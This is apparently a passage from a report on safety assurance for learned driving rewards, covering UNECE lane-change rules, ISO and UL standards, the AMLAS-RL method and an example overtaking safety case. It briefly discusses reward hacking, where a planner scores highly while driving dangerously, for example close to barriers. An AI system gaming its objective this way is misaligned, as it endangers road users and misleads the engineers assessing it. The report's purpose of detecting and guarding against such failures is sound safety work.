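If the automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the other vehicle at 30, the gap is 2 + 4.2 + 25, or about 31 metres, with the shorter delay and 36 metres with the longer one. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gave 96 metres for the same speeds, mainly because it allows for the car in front braking hard straight after the merge. A planner can therefore meet the legal limit while leaving a gap that is too short under a stricter safety model.

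If the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the system must assume that one is just out of range and travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit, capped at 160 km/h. Where the limit is 120 km/h, a car changing lanes at 90 km/h needs a rear sensor range of about 78 metres.

When another vehicle cuts in at a lower speed, the automated car must avoid a collision if:

TTC > speed difference / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

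The formula allows 0.35 seconds before braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the car is doing 30 metres per second and the other vehicle 22, the threshold is 1.02 seconds, or a gap of about 8 metres. The time is measured from when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the line. The rule applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point. When there is less time than the threshold, the system must still try to reduce the danger.

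There is no such number for border margin. The car must not cross a lane marking unintentionally, and UNECE measures a crossing from the outer edge of the front tyre. Because mirrors usually stick out further than tyres, a car could obey this rule with a mirror over the line. When the car moves partly into the next lane to pass an obstacle, it must keep a "sufficient" distance from the road boundary. The regulation also forbids unreasonable risk, so an authority could still reject a car that regularly passed 5 centimetres from a barrier, but the authority would have to decide for itself what margin is reasonable.

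A later amendment, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. All of these limits apply to the car's driving, so a developer can satisfy them with hard constraints even if the learned reward would have been higher for a smaller gap.

### Manoeuvres that the car starts itself

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. Such a system may change lanes when the driver commands it, when the driver confirms its suggestion, or without either. Before starting a manoeuvre that the driver has neither commanded nor confirmed, the system must give the driver enough notice to react. The original text did not specify the notice in seconds, and its section for detailed rules on these manoeuvres was empty.

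GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes an amendment that introduced provisions for them. The United Nations (2025) reports that amendments that seem to include this one became binding on 26 September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs records that a further draft went forward for a vote in June 2026, although Norway's representative warned that it might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

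Short notice could also cause late takeovers that teach a planner the wrong lesson. This gives developers who plan to train on takeovers a second reason to give drivers plenty of warning.

A single successful run on a test track is also weaker evidence for a learned planner than for a simple rule, because the planner may respond differently to tiny changes in its camera images. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) would clarify the repeatability requirements for algorithms that are not based on rules.

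### Three standards for building the argument

Regulations leave much of the safety argument to the manufacturer. Three voluntary standards help to fill this gap.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. The standard separates inadequate specification, such as a reward with no term for border margin, from inadequate performance, such as a camera that places a barrier 40 centimetres too far away. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger each hazard, such as a lane that narrows at roadworks, and improve the design or restrict where the system operates. They must also search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of, which is difficult if the clips shown to raters all come from ordinary driving.

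ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the whole vehicle, then set requirements for its data, test it, assemble an assurance argument and monitor it in use. For a learned reward, this suggests treating people's comparisons as safety-related data. For each type of border, a developer might require at least 500 comparisons in which one clip has a margin below 50 centimetres, rated by people who can see the measured distance.

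UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. It lists topics that the case must cover and calls for independent assessment, but it does not set a maximum crash rate. Developers also choose *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would show when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. For overtaking, one indicator could be the share of manoeuvres with a border margin below 50 centimetres.

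### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

None of these standards gives a detailed procedure for reinforcement learning. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) propose one, AMLAS-RL, adapted from an existing method designed for other kinds of machine learning. They demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones.

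| Stage | What the developers do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Set safety requirements for the learned component | Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions; spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones; hit the obstacle in at most 10% |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these for the engineers and flag conflicts with the task | Flag the limits on unsafe zones and collisions |
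| 3. Data management | Plan the training, internal tests and independent verification | Plan random trials, plus some that start near the obstacle |
| 4. Model learning | Write the reward, train the planner and log the choices | Reward progress; penalise unsafe zones and collisions |
| 5. Verification | Have a separate team test the planner | Find that it struggles near the obstacle |
| 6. Deployment | Test the whole system and log its errors | Not reached |

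In stage 4, the team records the reward function and any separate cost function in the development log. If the planner scores highly while behaving badly (*reward hacking*), the safety requirements may have been too vague to guide the reward's design. The team may then need to revisit those requirements, not just adjust the reward.

Suppose an overtaking planner learns to pass 5 centimetres from a barrier. Adding a penalty might fix that one case. If the developers instead add the requirement "stay at least 0.5 metres from every border", they also have to check whether the raters' clips, the internal tests and the verification plan cover it. This makes it harder to keep tuning the reward until the planner merely looks right, a practice Knox and colleagues found to be common.

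In the example, the planner passed its internal tests but did worse when the verification team started it 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

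Imrie and colleagues conclude that the planner failed the first two requirements near the obstacle, and advise returning to stage 3. This shows well why a separate team should test the difficult cases, but the statistics are weak. A success rate of 57.6% over 250 trials is compatible with a true rate above 60%. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the tests report an average, and an average of 15.5 could include many missions over 20.

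The reward formula also appears to contain a mistake. As printed, it subtracts a negative cost, so hitting the obstacle would add 10 points. The vehicle avoided the obstacle in most trials, so the error is probably in the paper and not in the code. But it shows that, besides logging a reward, someone has to score a crash and a safe run to check that the safe run scores higher.

The example uses a hand-written reward. If the reward were learned from people instead, the developers would have to plan the comparisons in stage 3, before fitting the reward in stage 4. The method's four data criteria (relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness) would then apply to the raters' clips as well as to the simulator. Imrie and colleagues recognise that stages 3 and 4 may overlap, and they plan to study this and to run a trial on a physical robot.

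### A short safety case for an overtaking reward

Suppose a developer wants to use a learned reward for motorway overtaking in dry daylight, at up to 30 metres per second. There is a hard limit of 0.5 metres from any border. The main claim is that the reward creates no unreasonable risk of hitting a border under these conditions. The figures below are illustrative.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining gap |
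|---|---|---|---|
| The feedback covers close approaches | Raters can only judge differences they see | 2,000 comparisons of different margins, with distances displayed | Simulated clips may make a small margin look less alarming |
| The reward favours safe margins | If only the border moves, a smaller margin should score lower | Margin sweeps at five speeds beside every type of border | Unusual borders and combinations with traffic |
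| Training does not exploit the reward | An exploit should worsen safety measures kept out of the reward | Closed-loop tests before and after training | Exploits that the simulator cannot reproduce |
| The limit works even if the reward is wrong | The limit blocks a trajectory whatever its score | 30,000 simulated overtakes with deliberately faulty rewards and no contact | Real map and steering errors; other traffic conditions |
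| The car stays safe in use | Shrinking margins give a warning before contacts occur | Margin records from the fleet; new tests after every update | A misplaced border also makes the recorded margin wrong |

The fourth row is probably the most valuable because it does not depend on the raters or the reward being right. Its 30,000 runs without contact show, with 95% confidence, that the contact rate is below one in 10,000, but only for the mix of situations in the test.

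The rows may also share a weakness, because the reward, the hard limit and the fleet's margin records could all rely on the same map. The developer could check the map by independently surveying a sample of barriers. They should also decide in advance what would reopen the case, such as a margin below 0.5 metres in more than one overtake in 1,000.

This claim covers only contact with a border. A full safety case would need similar claims for traffic approaching from behind and for the vehicle being passed. On a two-way road, it would also need to cover oncoming drivers, cyclists and the return to the lane.

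### Should regulators inspect the objective?

The argument for judging behaviour alone is that people are harmed by what a car does, not by the scores it assigns. The same reward can lead to different driving depending on the planner and its hard limits. Some planners, including those trained with DPO, have no separate reward to inspect. A rule about rewards could therefore favour one technology over another or soon become outdated.

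The Department for Transport focuses on behaviour. In public workshops it commissioned, people readily described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. Its draft principles leave out explainability, which it thinks other parts of the system can handle better.

Another objection to inspecting rewards is that regulators may not know how to do it. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a proposal for a UN working group, warned that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development. In January 2026, Canada's representative cautioned against treating regulation in this area as mature, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026).

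Behavioural tests are a slow way to find rare faults. They can require millions of merges, whereas scoring a few thousand trajectories could reveal that a reward does not account for the distance to a barrier. Also, one version of a planner may never exploit a flaw in its reward, but the next version, trained harder on the same reward, might.

Regulators already examine a system's design as well as its behaviour in some cases. Regulation 171 acknowledges that some requirements are easier to verify by examining the design, for example by analysing the system's control strategies. A reward function is arguably part of that design.

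The UN working group has since drafted a catalogue of 23 AI risks, with sections on specification and model training, and matched the risks to ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks (GlobalAutoRegs). By September 2026 it was revising a broader reference document that covers the same stages (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The group had discussed formally submitting this document in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The document would offer guidance rather than binding rules.

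The case for some inspection seems stronger, as long as authorities use it to find problems and not to replace driving tests. If a reward scores a crash above waiting, they have good reason to question the application, but a reward that passes every check may still produce a bad planner. Authorities could ask for the results of margin sweeps and crash comparisons as part of the safety case, without needing to prescribe weights or approve a formula. They could then choose some of the test trajectories themselves so that the developer could not prepare for all of them.
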